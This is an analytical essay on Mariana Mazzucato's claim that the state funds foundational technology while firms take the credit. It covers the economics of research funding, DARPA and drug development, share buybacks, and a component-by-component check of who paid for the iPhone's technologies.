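# Mariana Mazzucato's argument that the state funds foundational technology while firms receive the credit

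## How research is paid for, and where Mazzucato's argument came from

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argues that governments paid for much of the risky early research behind modern products such as the iPhone, and private companies then took the credit and most of the profit. She first made the case in *The Entrepreneurial State*, a 2011 pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, and then in a 2013 book of the same name. Some critics reject the argument and credit markets with the innovation. Others accept that public research was necessary but doubt that the state deserves so much of the credit.

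### Kinds of research

Official statistics divide research and development (R&D) into three types. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) defines basic research as work to gain new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product or process. A physicist who asks why some materials lose all electrical resistance when cold is doing basic research. Looking for such a material that can be cooled cheaply enough for use in power cables is applied research, and building and testing the cable is development.

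Real projects do not fit neatly into these categories. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing, used the label "basic science" while calling it unsatisfactory. The official figures also depend on how each company or university classifies its own work.

An invention is a new device or method, and it becomes an innovation when it is made into something people use or buy. Many years can pass between the two. Douglas Engelbart invented the computer mouse in about 1964 at the Stanford Research Institute, with military and space-agency funding, but Apple and Microsoft didn't sell the idea to a mass market until the 1980s. It can be true both that the state paid for the mouse and that private companies gave it to the public, which is one reason the two sides in this debate often argue about different things.

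### Why governments pay for research at all

When a firm discovers something, other people usually benefit too. Rivals copy it, customers get a better or cheaper product, and other researchers build on it. Economists call these benefits spillovers. The firm bears the whole cost of the research but collects only part of the gain, so it will turn down some projects that would have been worth doing. This is a market failure, a case in which a market produces too little or too much of something.

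The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank sceptical of public research funding, traces this idea to Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1605 that no individual could capture the full benefit of pure science. Economists connected with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force, developed the modern version around 1960. Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959. Its central point, as Nelson later summarised it in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, was that basic research makes later inventions possible, often a wide range of them, but nobody can predict which ones.

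Kenneth Arrow gave the argument its general form in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which treated research as the production of information and identified several problems with information as a good to sell. Research is risky, and no insurer will cover a failed project, because an insured company would have less reason to succeed. Information is also hard to trade, because buyers cannot judge its worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Any buyer can then pass it on cheaply to everyone else.

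Patents solve only part of this. Arrow imagined a researcher who discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the discovery's full value, the researcher would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, every later inventor it prompts to test similar metals, and everyone who profits from those inventors' results. No patent office could administer such a system. Even when a patent works, it creates waste, because sharing existing knowledge costs almost nothing and any price keeps out somebody who could have used it. Arrow thought basic research suffers most, because its only product is an input to further research, whose value is the hardest to foresee.

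Suppose a firm is considering a project that would cost $10 million and produce benefits worth $16 million. The firm can collect $7 million of that through sales and licences, and the other $9 million goes to rivals and customers. Society would gain $6 million, but the firm would lose $3 million, so it does not start. A grant of slightly more than $3 million would make the project profitable for the firm. If the firm always captures the same fraction of the benefits (seven sixteenths), it will not recover its costs on any $10 million project whose total benefit is less than about $23 million, and without a grant it will not take those projects on.

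If the firm could instead collect $11 million, with the other figures unchanged, it would have gone ahead without the grant. The grant would then buy nothing new, and public money would have crowded out private money. In either case, an outsider looking back would see a grant followed by a successful product. The record of who paid is not enough to show whether the grant was needed, and much of the argument over Mazzucato's examples is about this difficulty.

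Arrow concluded that research needs finance from government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria". That wording leaves room for universities and philanthropists, and Arrow noted that they, along with government, already carried out most basic research. But he thought it very hard to calculate how much a government should invest, and he cited his RAND colleague Charles Hitch, who believed that government allocation was biased against risky inventions. Hitch's view is nearly the opposite of what Mazzucato would later claim. The National Academies also acknowledged serious theoretical objections to public support, but judged that the evidence still favoured the general presumption that markets left alone invest too little in new knowledge. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect that some public funding is worthwhile, but it is not enough to establish whether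 a particular programme was.

### Who pays in the United States

Large-scale federal funding of research began with the Second World War, before any of this theory. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, urged Washington in his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* to keep funding science in peacetime. The Cato Institute gives a less flattering account, in which Bush feared losing the corps of government-funded scientists he had recruited.

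The latest official figures are estimates for 2024. The United States spent $993 billion on R&D that year. By the National Science Board's count, businesses paid for 75% of it and the federal government for 19%, with universities, charities and state governments covering the rest. The federal share depends heavily on the type of work:

| Type | Spending in 2024 | Share of all R&D | Federal share of the funding |
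|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $145 billion | 15% | 40% |
| Applied research | $180 billion | 18% | 26% |
| Experimental development | $668 billion | 67% | about 12% (by subtraction) |

Both sides of the debate can cite funding figures that support their case. Business pays for three quarters of all US research and development. The federal government is still the largest funder of basic research, though business is not far behind at 34%.

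In 1964 the federal government funded 67% of American R&D and business 31%, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), a brief from the government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Business has been the larger funder since 1980. According to the National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), the federal government continued to fund most basic research until 2012, and its share has stayed below half since then.

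Federal R&D funding fell from 1.86% of national output in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024. But the yearly tables in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, another of the center's briefs, show that it rose from $78 billion to $148 billion in constant 2017 dollars over the same period. The federal share of the country's R&D spending shrank mainly because business spending grew about sixteenfold. The older shares matter more than today's for Mazzucato's historical examples, since the research behind the internet and satellite positioning dates from decades when the federal government paid for half or more of the country's R&D.

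The federal government also pays others to do much of the research it funds. Federal laboratories and research centres carried out about 43% of federally funded R&D in 2023, and universities and companies did most of the rest. Professors and corporate engineers on government contracts did much of what people call government research.

The 2024 figures largely predate the second Trump administration's cuts. The center's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024* (2026) puts federal commitments for fiscal year 2025 at $194.1 billion, down 2.3% after inflation. The disruption was greater than that modest fall suggests. In *Reverse Sputnik*, Burrows counts more than 7,800 research grants that the administration terminated or froze in its first year.

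### The agencies and the Bayh-Dole Act

Three American agencies and one programme come up often in this debate. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies to try to develop risky technologies that might have military uses. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research across science and engineering, mostly at universities. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund medical research and run their own laboratories. The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which Congress created in 1982, reserves part of the larger agencies' research budgets for small firms.

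The Defense Department, which includes DARPA, accounted for half of federal R&D commitments in fiscal year 2024, and the health department, which includes NIH, accounted for a quarter. NSF's share was only 4%, but the foundation is important to universities because it supports over 21,000 graduate students.

Before 1980 the government usually kept the patents on inventions it had paid for, and many of them sat unused. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities and small firms own such patents and license them for profit, and a presidential memorandum extended the policy to larger companies in 1983. The government keeps a free licence for its own use and can, in limited circumstances, make an owner license the invention to others. The Act generally does not require owners to pay the Treasury a share of what they earn from the invention.

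Supporters of the law credit it with bringing laboratory results to market, since few companies will spend heavily on developing something a competitor can copy. But the law is hard to reconcile with the original case for public funding. If the public pays for basic research so that anyone may use the results, it loses part of that benefit when the results are patented. Nelson thought the results of basic research belong in the public domain, and conceded in the later essay that he had underestimated how far people could patent them.

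### From a pamphlet to a research programme

Mazzucato, then at the Open University, wrote the 2011 pamphlet to oppose the spending cuts of Britain's new coalition government. The Chancellor, George Osborne, had told Parliament in June 2010 that the public sector was crowding out the private sector, and in March 2011 the Prime Minister, David Cameron, promised to take on the "enemies of enterprise" in government departments. Mazzucato argued in response that the United States, supposedly the home of free markets, had run a "hidden" industrial policy for three decades through bodies such as DARPA, SBIR and NIH.

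Mazzucato started from the market-failure theory, in which Arrow had government fill the gaps that firms leave, but she thought it gave the state too small a role. She argued that the state acts before firms do, taking the early risk and creating new markets, even in work well past basic research.

Even so, the pamphlet's proposals suited a time of austerity. Mazzucato labelled five of its first six recommendations as actual or potential savings. These included cutting tax reliefs for small firms, abandoning a planned tax break on patent income, and having the government recoup part of the return when an investment with significant public support succeeds. Kitty Ussher, the director of Demos, worried in the preface that readers would associate the whole argument with the failed industrial policies of the 1970s.

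Mazzucato described her pamphlet as drawing together recent academic literature to reach new policy conclusions. The sociologist Fred Block had written in 2008 of a "hidden developmental state" in the United States, borrowing a term that the political scientist Chalmers Johnson had applied to Japan in 1982. The economist Vernon Ruttan had traced aircraft, computers, the internet and other technologies to military spending in a 2006 book, and William Lazonick, whom Mazzucato thanks in the pamphlet, had studied how American corporations use their profits. Block reviewed her 2013 book warmly in *You Didn't Build That*, for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. His praise is informed but is not independent confirmation, because, as he disclosed in the review, some of the book's evidence came from his own research and from *State of Innovation*, a volume he edited with Matthew Keller.

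Mazzucato reached a wider audience and made a sharper claim about who deserves the reward. Her page for *The Entrepreneurial State*, subtitled "Debunking public vs. private sector myths", lists editions in 21 countries. Her later books turn from the historical record to proposals. *Mission Economy* (2021) uses the Moon landing as a model for mission-oriented policy, which organises public investment around a stated goal. *The Common Good Economy* followed in 2026.

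After fifteen years of argument, the two sides mostly agree on some of the facts. Few people deny, for example, that public money helped fund the internet. The two sides disagree about what follows from these facts, particularly on three questions.

One question is whether the technologies would have come without public money, perhaps later or in another form. Nelson addressed a version of this question in *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a reply in *Issues in Science and Technology* to the biochemist Terence Kealey, who opposes public funding of science. Nelson granted part of Kealey's case but pointed to agriculture, and to drug companies that develop medicines with their own money while relying on knowledge from publicly funded research.

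Another question is how to divide the credit for a product that could not have existed without both public research and private development. The last question is whether taxpayers have already had their return through taxes, jobs and the products themselves, or whether companies still owe them something more direct.

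## Mazzucato's case that the state takes the early risk

Mazzucato's argument combines four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The state paid for the foundations of major technologies. | Records that link public grants and contracts to the specific work later products depend on |
| The state paid before private investors would. | The dates of the first public and private money, and grounds for thinking private investors would have stayed away |
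| The state chose directions and built markets, and did not merely repair market failures. | Signs that officials set a goal firms were not pursuing, and that a market grew out of it |
| The rewards went mainly to others. | An account of everyone's gains, including wages, taxes and benefits to customers, and a rule for what each party was due |

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. If a government funds a discovery that a company would have made a year later, it has paid for the foundation but changed very little. A government that funds only basic research is doing what Arrow recommended, so explaining it requires no new theory.

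In *The inclusive entrepreneurial state*, Mazzucato (2022) complains that economists see the state as a lender of last resort when it has often been an "investor of first resort". She grants that private companies matter and that public investments sometimes fail, but she argues that in biotechnology, nanotechnology and green energy, businesses tended to follow the state, investing only once returns were in clear sight.

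Mazzucato's general evidence that the state funds foundational technology comes largely from other scholars. Ruttan found that government investment had been important to all six groups of technologies in his book, but he thought nuclear power was the only one that would probably not exist without it. Mazzucato also reports Block and Keller's finding that 77 of the 88 most important innovations between 1971 and 2006, judged by the annual awards of *R&D Magazine*, depended fully on federal support. The magazine gives about 100 awards every year, so the 88 must be a selection, and Mazzucato does not explain how it was made.

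### Why public money goes first

The theory starts from the American economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where the situation is too unlike earlier ones for past results to be a guide. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example of uncertainty. Mazzucato puts early innovation in the same category, because an investor cannot work out the expected return on a technology that nobody has built, for customers who do not yet exist.

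Some of her figures instead describe ordinary risk, where the odds are known. She writes that a new drug takes up to 17 years and about $403 million to develop, and that only one compound in 10,000 reaches the approval stage. A large company can cope with such long odds by testing many compounds. Knight's idea of uncertainty fits an earlier stage better, such as the years when nobody knew whether genetic engineering would produce any medicines.

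Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, usually last ten years. Their managers prefer to sell those stakes within three to five years, because early profits help them raise the next fund. In a 2014 talk, Mazzucato contrasted this with the 15 to 20 years that government programmes can wait. The risk of loss is also highest at the start. Estimates in the pamphlet put it at 66% for seed investments, the earliest kind, and at 20% by the third stage of funding.

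Mazzucato illustrates the point with a lunch in California in 1984. Thomas Perkins, whose venture firm had helped start the biotechnology company Genentech, was praising risk-taking investors to the French president, François Mitterrand. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist with a Nobel Prize, interrupted to ask where those investors had been in the 1950s and 1960s, "when all the funding had to be done in the basic science".

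But venture capital is only one kind of private money, so showing that venture capitalists arrive late does not show that private investors in general do. Mazzucato cites estimates that two federal programmes, one of them SBIR, supplied 20% to 25% of all funding for early-stage technology firms in the United States. That was two to eight times what venture capitalists invested, which supports her view of them, but it also means that at least three quarters of the early money came from somewhere else. Business angels, wealthy individuals who back start-ups, put in about as much as the government did.

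Another limit of the argument from uncertainty is that it gives no reason to expect the state to choose well. Uncertainty explains why a patient investor might have to go first, but if nobody can assign odds to a new technology, government officials can't either. Mazzucato answers that governments should spread their money over many projects, expect most to fail, and build agencies that learn from the failures.

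### Fixing markets and creating them

Under the standard theory, a government should act only where it can identify a market failure, and only if the gain outweighs the damage that clumsy or captured officials might do. The theory therefore favours neutral tools such as a research tax credit, which lowers the cost of all research and leaves companies to decide what to study.

Mazzucato (2015), in *From Market Fixing to Market-Creating*, accepts that this theory works for some confined problems but objects that it takes the market as given. Before the internet existed, there was no internet market to repair, and a government that wanted one had to decide to build it. She adds that public money for the internet funded applied work and the early financing of companies as well as basic research. Governments also created demand, for instance by buying semiconductors in bulk when they were still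 expensive, which helped lower their cost.

Mazzucato takes part of her reasoning from the economist Giovanni Dosi. Dosi argues that engineers and companies work within a shared idea of which problems are worth solving and how to solve them. Prices help them choose among the options they can see, and so affect how fast technology advances, but do much less to move them towards options outside the shared idea. If the whole economy is heading in a poor direction, such as dependence on fossil fuels, Mazzucato thinks somebody outside the market has to set a new one. She says the state should tilt the playing field, whereas the standard advice is to level it.

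Mazzucato argues that seeing the state only as a fixer causes practical problems. Cost-benefit analysis measures whether a repair was worth its price, but she thinks it has no good way to value an industry that did not exist before. She still makes the objection in 2026, in *The Common Good Economy*, arguing that governments that only patch problems are always reacting to them.

The standard theory can accommodate much of this. Arrow had already argued that private investors avoid risky research, and Mazzucato's own list of recognised market failures includes the lack of finance for uncertain projects. The disagreement is over whether officials can pick directions well. Settling it would require a list of the directions governments have chosen, including the bad ones. Mazzucato names Concorde as a failure but mostly discusses successes. She also says that suitable measures for this kind of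 policy do not yet exist, which makes her claim about creating markets hard to test.

### How DARPA worked

DARPA is her best evidence that officials can choose directions for research. The US government created the agency in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and gave it some of the military's research money for ideas that might not produce results for ten or twenty years. When Mazzucato described it in 2011, it had a budget of more than $3 billion a year and only 240 staff. Its programme managers serve for four to six years, and she thinks these short contracts make them more willing to take risks.

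Her account of their method comes mainly from Fred Block. A manager, often a leading scientist or engineer, chooses a technical problem and pays several groups in universities, start-ups and large companies to work on it at once. The manager brings the groups together at workshops, where they share results and warn one another of dead ends. Groups that make no progress lose their funding to others that do. When something works, the manager helps get it to market by introducing a researcher to an investor, finding a larger company to sell the product or arranging a government contract.

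DARPA also increased the number of people who could work on its problems. In the 1960s it paid for new computer science departments at American universities. In the 1970s it covered the cost of turning chip designs into prototypes at a laboratory linked to the University of Southern California, so anyone with a better design could have it made. It also funded small new firms, whose competition put pressure on the large defence contractors, which had been resisting demands for riskier work.

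This goes well beyond funding basic research, and it supports the claim that the state chose directions. It is weaker evidence of how often the state chose well, because Mazzucato doesn't count the DARPA programmes that failed. The method may also be hard to copy. She cites the economist David Mowery's warning that transferring lessons from one such programme to another is dangerous, since fields like defence and health work so differently.

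Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, is her most recent example. In the late 1990s a small group at NSF and in the Clinton White House pressed for a national programme. The president's science advisers argued in 1999 that industry generally invests in products it can sell within three to five years, while many uses of nanotechnology were ten to twenty years away. By 2011 the government was spending about $1.8 billion a year through 13 agencies. The case fits her claims about timing and direction well, but in 2011 it did not yet show that the state had chosen the right technology. Mazzucato conceded that nanotechnology had not yet had much economic impact because so little of the research had reached the market.

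### Where new drugs come from

Mazzucato argues that public laboratories do the riskiest work in medicine too, while drug companies prefer safer projects. She first cites the 1,072 drugs that the US drug regulator approved between 1993 and 2004. Only 357 were new molecular entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient the regulator had never approved before, and only 146 of those received its priority rating for likely advances in treatment. Most of the rest were variations on existing drugs.

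Mazzucato then gives two different figures for the public share of the new molecular entities. The first is two thirds, for drugs discovered in "the last ten years". It comes from a 2004 book by Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so the ten years must have ended well before the pamphlet appeared in 2011. The second figure, two pages later, is 75%. Mazzucato gives no source or dates for it, although it follows her figures for 1993 to 2004. It includes public laboratories in other countries, such as those of Britain's Medical Research Council, as well as NIH.

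Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was counted. The pamphlet says that the drugs "trace their research" to public laboratories, which could mean that a laboratory made the molecule, held a patent on it, or discovered the protein in the body that the drug acts on. Suppose an NIH-funded professor identifies such a protein, and a company then designs a molecule to block it and pays for the trials. That drug would count as public in origin under a loose rule but not under a strict one. Without knowing which rule was used, nobody can check the 75% or compare it with other estimates, so it should not be used as a measurement.

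In 2015 Mazzucato made a more cautious claim, again citing Angell but giving no percentage. She argued that NIH spending is the source of most of the radical new drugs, those with a priority rating, while companies concentrate on smaller improvements and on development.

Individual cases are easier to verify. Research at the Medical Research Council in the 1970s led to monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body. Many treatments for cancer and arthritis are based on them. Cases like this support the claim that public money paid for foundational technology, but they can't show what companies would have discovered on their own. Later studies of NIH funding have tried to estimate that.

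### The risk-reward nexus

The claim about rewards has its fullest statement in a paper that Mazzucato wrote with William Lazonick. Lazonick and Mazzucato (2013), in *The risk-reward nexus in the innovation-inequality relationship*, ask who takes the risks of innovation, who receives the gains, and how the two came apart. Their answer depends on three features of innovation:

- It is uncertain. Taxpayers, workers and investors all commit money or effort with no guaranteed return, and because nobody can measure the risks exactly, people can argue afterwards about who took them. A group that persuades others it took most of the risk can claim most of the reward.
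- It is collective. Many people contribute, and their contributions are so intertwined that it is hard to say how much each one added.
- It is cumulative. Each advance builds on earlier ones, so years can pass between the first investment and the first profit.

The delay lets some investors collect more than they contributed. Lazonick and Mazzucato picture innovation as a curve that rises over time. A late investor adds only a thin slice to the area under the curve, but can collect a large part of the whole area by controlling the company when it starts to sell a product or lists its shares on the stock market. The share price at that point reflects decades of earlier work, much of it by people who own no shares in the company.

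Lazonick and Mazzucato dispute the well-known argument that shareholders should get a company's profit because only they bear the risk. On this view, a company pays its workers, suppliers and lenders agreed amounts, while shareholders get whatever is left, which may be nothing. Lazonick and Mazzucato reply that most shareholders buy their shares from other investors, which puts no new money into the company, and can sell whenever they like. Taxpayers who fund early research have no guaranteed return and no stake they can sell.

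The reply is only partly convincing. According to the same paper, the creation of the NASDAQ stock market in 1971 drew money into venture capital because it gave early investors a quick way to sell. People who buy shares later therefore help pay for innovation indirectly, by making early investment safer. By the paper's own account, the vast majority of start-ups backed by venture capital also fail. Fortunes like Mark Zuckerberg's, its example of excessive reward, look less excessive once the losing investments are counted too.

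Claiming that anyone takes too much requires a standard of fairness. In a footnote, Lazonick and Mazzucato define a fair division as one that shares the gains "in proportion to the productive contributions" of those involved. But the sentence the footnote is attached to describes fairness as rewards in proportion to the risks taken, and the two standards can give quite different results.

Suppose a public agency puts $10 million into a technology at the seed stage, a venture fund adds $30 million at the third stage, and the result is worth $100 million. If money is a rough measure of contribution, the agency should get $25 million and the fund $75 million. At the pamphlet's loss rates, the agency stood to lose $6.6 million on average (66% of $10 million) and the fund $6 million (20% of $30 million). Dividing the $100 million in proportion to these expected losses gives the agency about $52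 million, roughly double its share by money invested, and the fund about $48 million. This calculation requires known odds, which Mazzucato says do not exist for the most important early investments.

Lazonick and Mazzucato admit that the risks and contributions are hard to measure, but they believe careful study can still identify clearly unfair divisions. That may be true in extreme cases, though it is a weaker claim than a formula would support.

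### Share buybacks

Their main example of unfair reward at established companies is the share buyback, in which a company buys its own shares on the stock market. This tends to raise the share price, which benefits executives because much of their pay comes in stock options. Until 1982, American regulators could treat large buybacks as illegal market manipulation. A rule adopted that November protected companies from that charge if they kept each day's purchases below a quarter of the normal trading volume and avoided the start and end of the trading day.

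Buybacks then grew enormously. Lazonick and Mazzucato examined 459 large American companies over about a decade and found that the companies spent $2.6 trillion on buybacks, or 54% of their profits, and paid out another 40% as dividends. Microsoft's buybacks and dividends came to 138% of its profits between 2001 and 2010. In 2009 it announced its first mass layoff, of 5,000 people, and borrowed $3.75 billion, mainly to help pay for buybacks. Lazonick and Mazzucato would ban buybacks or severely restrict them, so that companies had more to spend on research and training.

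These figures are good evidence of where the profits went, but weaker evidence that buybacks reduced innovation. Shareholders can put the money into other companies, and the paper does not test what the firms would otherwise have done with it. The figures also do not show how much of the profit came from public research, since a company that had never used such research could buy back its shares too.

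### Why the story about innovation matters to her

Mazzucato argues that the usual account of innovation, in which entrepreneurs create and governments get in the way, understates the state's contribution and overstates everyone else's, which helps others justify a larger share of the income. Venture capital is her and Lazonick's best example. In the late 1970s, its trade association helped persuade Congress to cut the top tax rate on capital gains from almost 40% to 20% by the early 1980s, and the industry has continued to insist that it needs low taxes to take risks.

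She thinks the story also weakens public agencies from the inside. An agency that sees itself as a mere helper of business has little reason to ask for a share of the profits when it negotiates with a company. It may also contract out its technical work, which makes it harder to recruit talented people, and the agency becomes less capable as a result. Taxpayers hear about failures such as the solar company Solyndra but seldom learn which successes they paid for, so they have little reason to defend the agencies' budgets.

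The argument about bargaining is plausible, but the one about budgets fits less well with Mazzucato's own evidence. NIH funding rose in cash terms in every year but one between 1970 and 2009, and the nanotechnology programme received billions of dollars. By her account, politicians in this period praised free markets and hid industrial policy to prevent a backlash. If so, obscurity may have protected some of these programmes, and giving the state more public credit could also bring them more opposition.

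## Who paid for the technologies in the iPhone

Mazzucato devotes a chapter of *The Entrepreneurial State* to Apple, and the iPhone has become her best-known example. It is also one of the easiest to check, because each part of the phone has its own record of who paid for what and when. Those records can at least show whether she has the funders right.

### The figure and its forerunner

The chapter's main exhibit, a figure called "Origins of popular Apple products", lists about a dozen technologies used in the iPod, iPhone and iPad, with a public funder for each, such as DARPA, the Department of Energy or the US Army. In *The case of the iPhone (II)*, the blogger José Luis Ricón (2015) checked most of the entries against the chapter's references and noted that the figure was developed from a White House chart about the iPod.

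That chart appeared in *American Competitiveness Initiative* (2006), a booklet in which two White House offices, the Domestic Policy Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued for more spending on science. The chart, which cites no sources, covers five parts of the iPod. It credits the Department of Energy with research behind the hard drive and the battery, and the Defense Department, NSF and NIH with research behind the display. It lists the Army Research Office beside sound compression, and DARPA and IBM together beside memory chips.

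President George W. Bush's officials used the chart to make the standard argument for public research, presenting the iPod as an illustration of "the unexpected benefits of basic research". Their booklet opens with Bush's remark that "the role of government is not to create wealth". Mazzucato drew a bolder conclusion from much the same material, writing in *Slate* in 2013 that all the technologies behind the phone's smart features owed their "vision and funding to the state". The state's funding is documented, but if nobody expected the benefits, they are weak evidence that the state also supplied the vision.

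The claims also became stronger as other people repeated them. In May 2006 the White House (2006) said only that the iPod "drew on years of government-funded research" in three fields. Five years later the Association of American Universities adapted the chart for a leaflet, *Basic Research Funded by the Federal Government* (2011). The original chart listed Department of Energy money for work on thin metal films as the foundation for a 1988 discovery in magnetism. In the universities' version, the department had funded the discovery itself, although the discoverers worked in France and Germany. The leaflet also left IBM out of the entry on chips. American universities depend on federal grants, so the association had an interest in the stronger version.

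Mazzucato's wording varies. In the book, she credits government and military support for "nearly every state-of-the-art technology" in the iPod, iPhone and iPad. On her web page for the book, the claim covers "every technology" that makes the iPhone smart. In a 2015 interview with Lynn Parramore, *What the Steve Jobs Movie Won't Tell You About Apple's Success*, she went further and said that "everything you can do with an iPhone was government-funded". In the *Harvard Business Review* in 2013, she wrote only "many". One privately funded technology is enough to refute "every", but not "nearly every" or "many".

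The table below lists first the parts that the state built, then those it helped fund, and then those where its role was small.

| Component | Public money Mazzucato cites | Private work | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | US military | Chip makers and firms such as Garmin made receivers small and cheap | Built: the US government created the system and still runs it |
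| Internet and web | DARPA; the European physics laboratory CERN | Networks, browsers and online services | Built: public bodies created the foundations of both |
| Siri | DARPA | A start-up, then Apple, made the product | Built: DARPA commissioned the underlying research |
| Camera sensor | None (not in her figure) | Photobit and many other chip makers | Built: a NASA laboratory developed the design |
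| Hard drive (iPod only) | Department of Energy, DARPA | IBM turned the discovery into a product | Helped fund: mainly European money, for the discovery |
| Touch screen | British defence laboratory, CERN, NSF, a CIA-linked programme | Bell Labs, FingerWorks, Apple | Helped fund: several public bodies paid for parts of it |
| Display | US Army, DARPA, NSF, NIH | RCA, Hoffmann-La Roche, Merck, Japanese manufacturers | Helped fund: British defence money was at least as important |
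| Battery | Department of Energy, NSF | Exxon, Sony | Helped fund: university research came first, but before the US grants she cites |
| Signal processing | Army Research Office | IBM | Helped fund: the Army supported an inexpensive piece of mathematics |
| Microprocessor | DARPA | Intel, Texas Instruments | Slight: DARPA's work on chip design came later |
| Memory chips | DARPA | IBM, Intel, Hitachi | Slight, on the evidence offered |
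| Cellular network | US military | Bell Labs and telephone companies | Slight, on the evidence offered |

The book's "nearly every" is defensible if public money at any stage is enough to credit the state. By that generous standard, companies could also claim nearly every part, since private work appears in every row. Some of her stronger statements fail even by that standard. In 2014 she told readers of the *Financial Times* blog Alphaville that every technology that makes the iPhone smart traces its funding to a US government agency, although her own chapter traces touch sensing to a British laboratory.

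### Parts that public agencies built

GPS fits Mazzucato's argument best. The American government decided it needed the system for military reasons, paid for all the research and construction, and was the first customer. The physicist Richard Jones points out in *Did the government build the iPhone?* that the government therefore bore both the technical and the market risk, because contractors would have been paid even if the satellites had failed and nobody had to guess whether a market existed. The armed forces then paid to shrink receivers from the size of a cabinet to fit inside guided weapons. Prices fell far enough for companies such as Garmin to sell receivers to the public. When Jones wrote, the system still cost the government a little over $1 billion a year.

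Governments also paid for the early development of the internet. DARPA funded the first network and the rules that let separate networks exchange data. The web began later at CERN, which European governments fund jointly. Companies then did most of the work of connecting homes and phones to the internet.

DARPA also started the research behind Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant. It asked SRI, the former Stanford Research Institute, to lead CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), a project involving 20 universities to build an office assistant for military staff. SRI then formed a start-up to sell the technology, and Apple bought it in 2010. Ricón accepts this account but doubts its importance, because Microsoft and Google developed similar assistants separately and, he says, few people really used Siri. Apple's release dates support him. The first iPhone went on sale in 2007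 without Siri or GPS. Apple added GPS in 2008 and Siri in 2011, when the phone was already a great success.

The camera sensor strengthens Mazzucato's case, although it is missing from her figure. In the 1990s NASA wanted space missions to be "faster, better, cheaper". Eric Fossum, an engineer at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, designed an image sensor that factories could make with the standard process for computer chips. It cost much less than the existing type, which needed a special process. Fossum's company, Photobit, took the design out of the laboratory in 1995, and many other chip makers followed. A public agency set the goal, a public laboratory met it, and private investment followed, as her theory predicts. However, the market risk was small because, as Jones notes, digital photography was already growing fast, so a cheaper sensor was sure to find buyers.

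Jones adds the accelerometer, which detects which way up the phone is. Its first markets were missiles and navigation systems. Later, manufacturers learned to make accelerometers with chip-making methods, and carmakers bought them in large numbers to trigger airbags. The state contributed mainly by buying them early, at a high price.

### Hard drives

A hard drive stores data as tiny magnetised spots on a spinning disk, and a sensor called a read head detects them. Smaller spots let the disk hold more, but each one gives a weaker signal. In 1988 Albert Fert in France and Peter Grünberg in Germany independently discovered giant magnetoresistance, in which a stack of extremely thin metal layers, some magnetic and some not, changes its electrical resistance sharply in a magnetic field. A read head built from such a stack can detect much weaker signals. The two shared the Nobel Prize in Physics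 in 2007.

Governments paid for both discoveries, but the work also relied on corporate research. Fert and Grünberg made their samples with molecular beam epitaxy, which scientists at Bell Labs and IBM had helped develop. The method lays down thin layers precisely, but it was too slow for a factory. Stuart Parkin's group at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California used sputtering, a quicker and cheaper method already used in IBM's manufacturing, and tested more than 30,000 combinations of layers. IBM was applying the discovery to disk drives by 1991. It announced the first products in 1997, and they held eight times as much data as competing drives. After IBM licensed the technology, practically every hard drive came to use it within a few years.

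Mazzucato presents this history as proof that the state helped with commercialisation as well as research. Her evidence includes the ties between Grünberg's laboratory and Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and the grants Grünberg received from the US Department of Energy. But these grants paid for research. DARPA did support applied work, starting with $5 million in 1995, which companies matched. By then IBM had been working on drives for about four years, and the DARPA project was meant to produce a new kind of memory chip. The agency eventually spent about $100 million on a larger programme that included IBM and three other companies.

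Ricón concludes that IBM made the crucial step from laboratory to product. He relies heavily on a 2009 article by the historian Patrick McCray, which Mazzucato also cites. McCray objected in a comment under Ricón's post that DARPA had helped fund research underlying IBM's work in the 1990s, and that the state had funded the original French and German discoveries. Ricón agreed about the discoveries. DARPA's first $5 million came two years before IBM's drives, although Ricón had written that the state began to invest once products were on the market.

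It remains unclear how much DARPA's money helped IBM. McCray credits it with a "not-insignificant role" in building up the research community but warns against assuming that it caused the growth in papers and patents. In any case, this technology is more relevant to the iPod than to the iPhone, which has always stored its data on flash memory chips.

### Touch screens

Most phones sense a finger by how it disturbs an electric field, a method called capacitive sensing. Mazzucato traces it to E. A. Johnson, who worked on touch screens in the 1960s at the Royal Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory. Ricón does not dispute this. In 1972 Bent Stumpe, an engineer at CERN, took only a few days to propose a touch screen for the control room of a particle accelerator. CERN installed the screens in 1973 and used them until 2008. Apple's click wheel, the touch-sensitive ring on the iPod,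 also used capacitive sensing.

Her next example is less convincing. Samuel Hurst, who invented a screen that responds to pressure, worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government laboratory in Tennessee, but the invention was not part of its research. He had the idea while on leave at the University of Kentucky, where he faced a stack of paper charts that would have taken two graduate students about two months to read. After returning to Oak Ridge, he recruited nine friends, and they built the devices in three basements, partly at night and at weekends.

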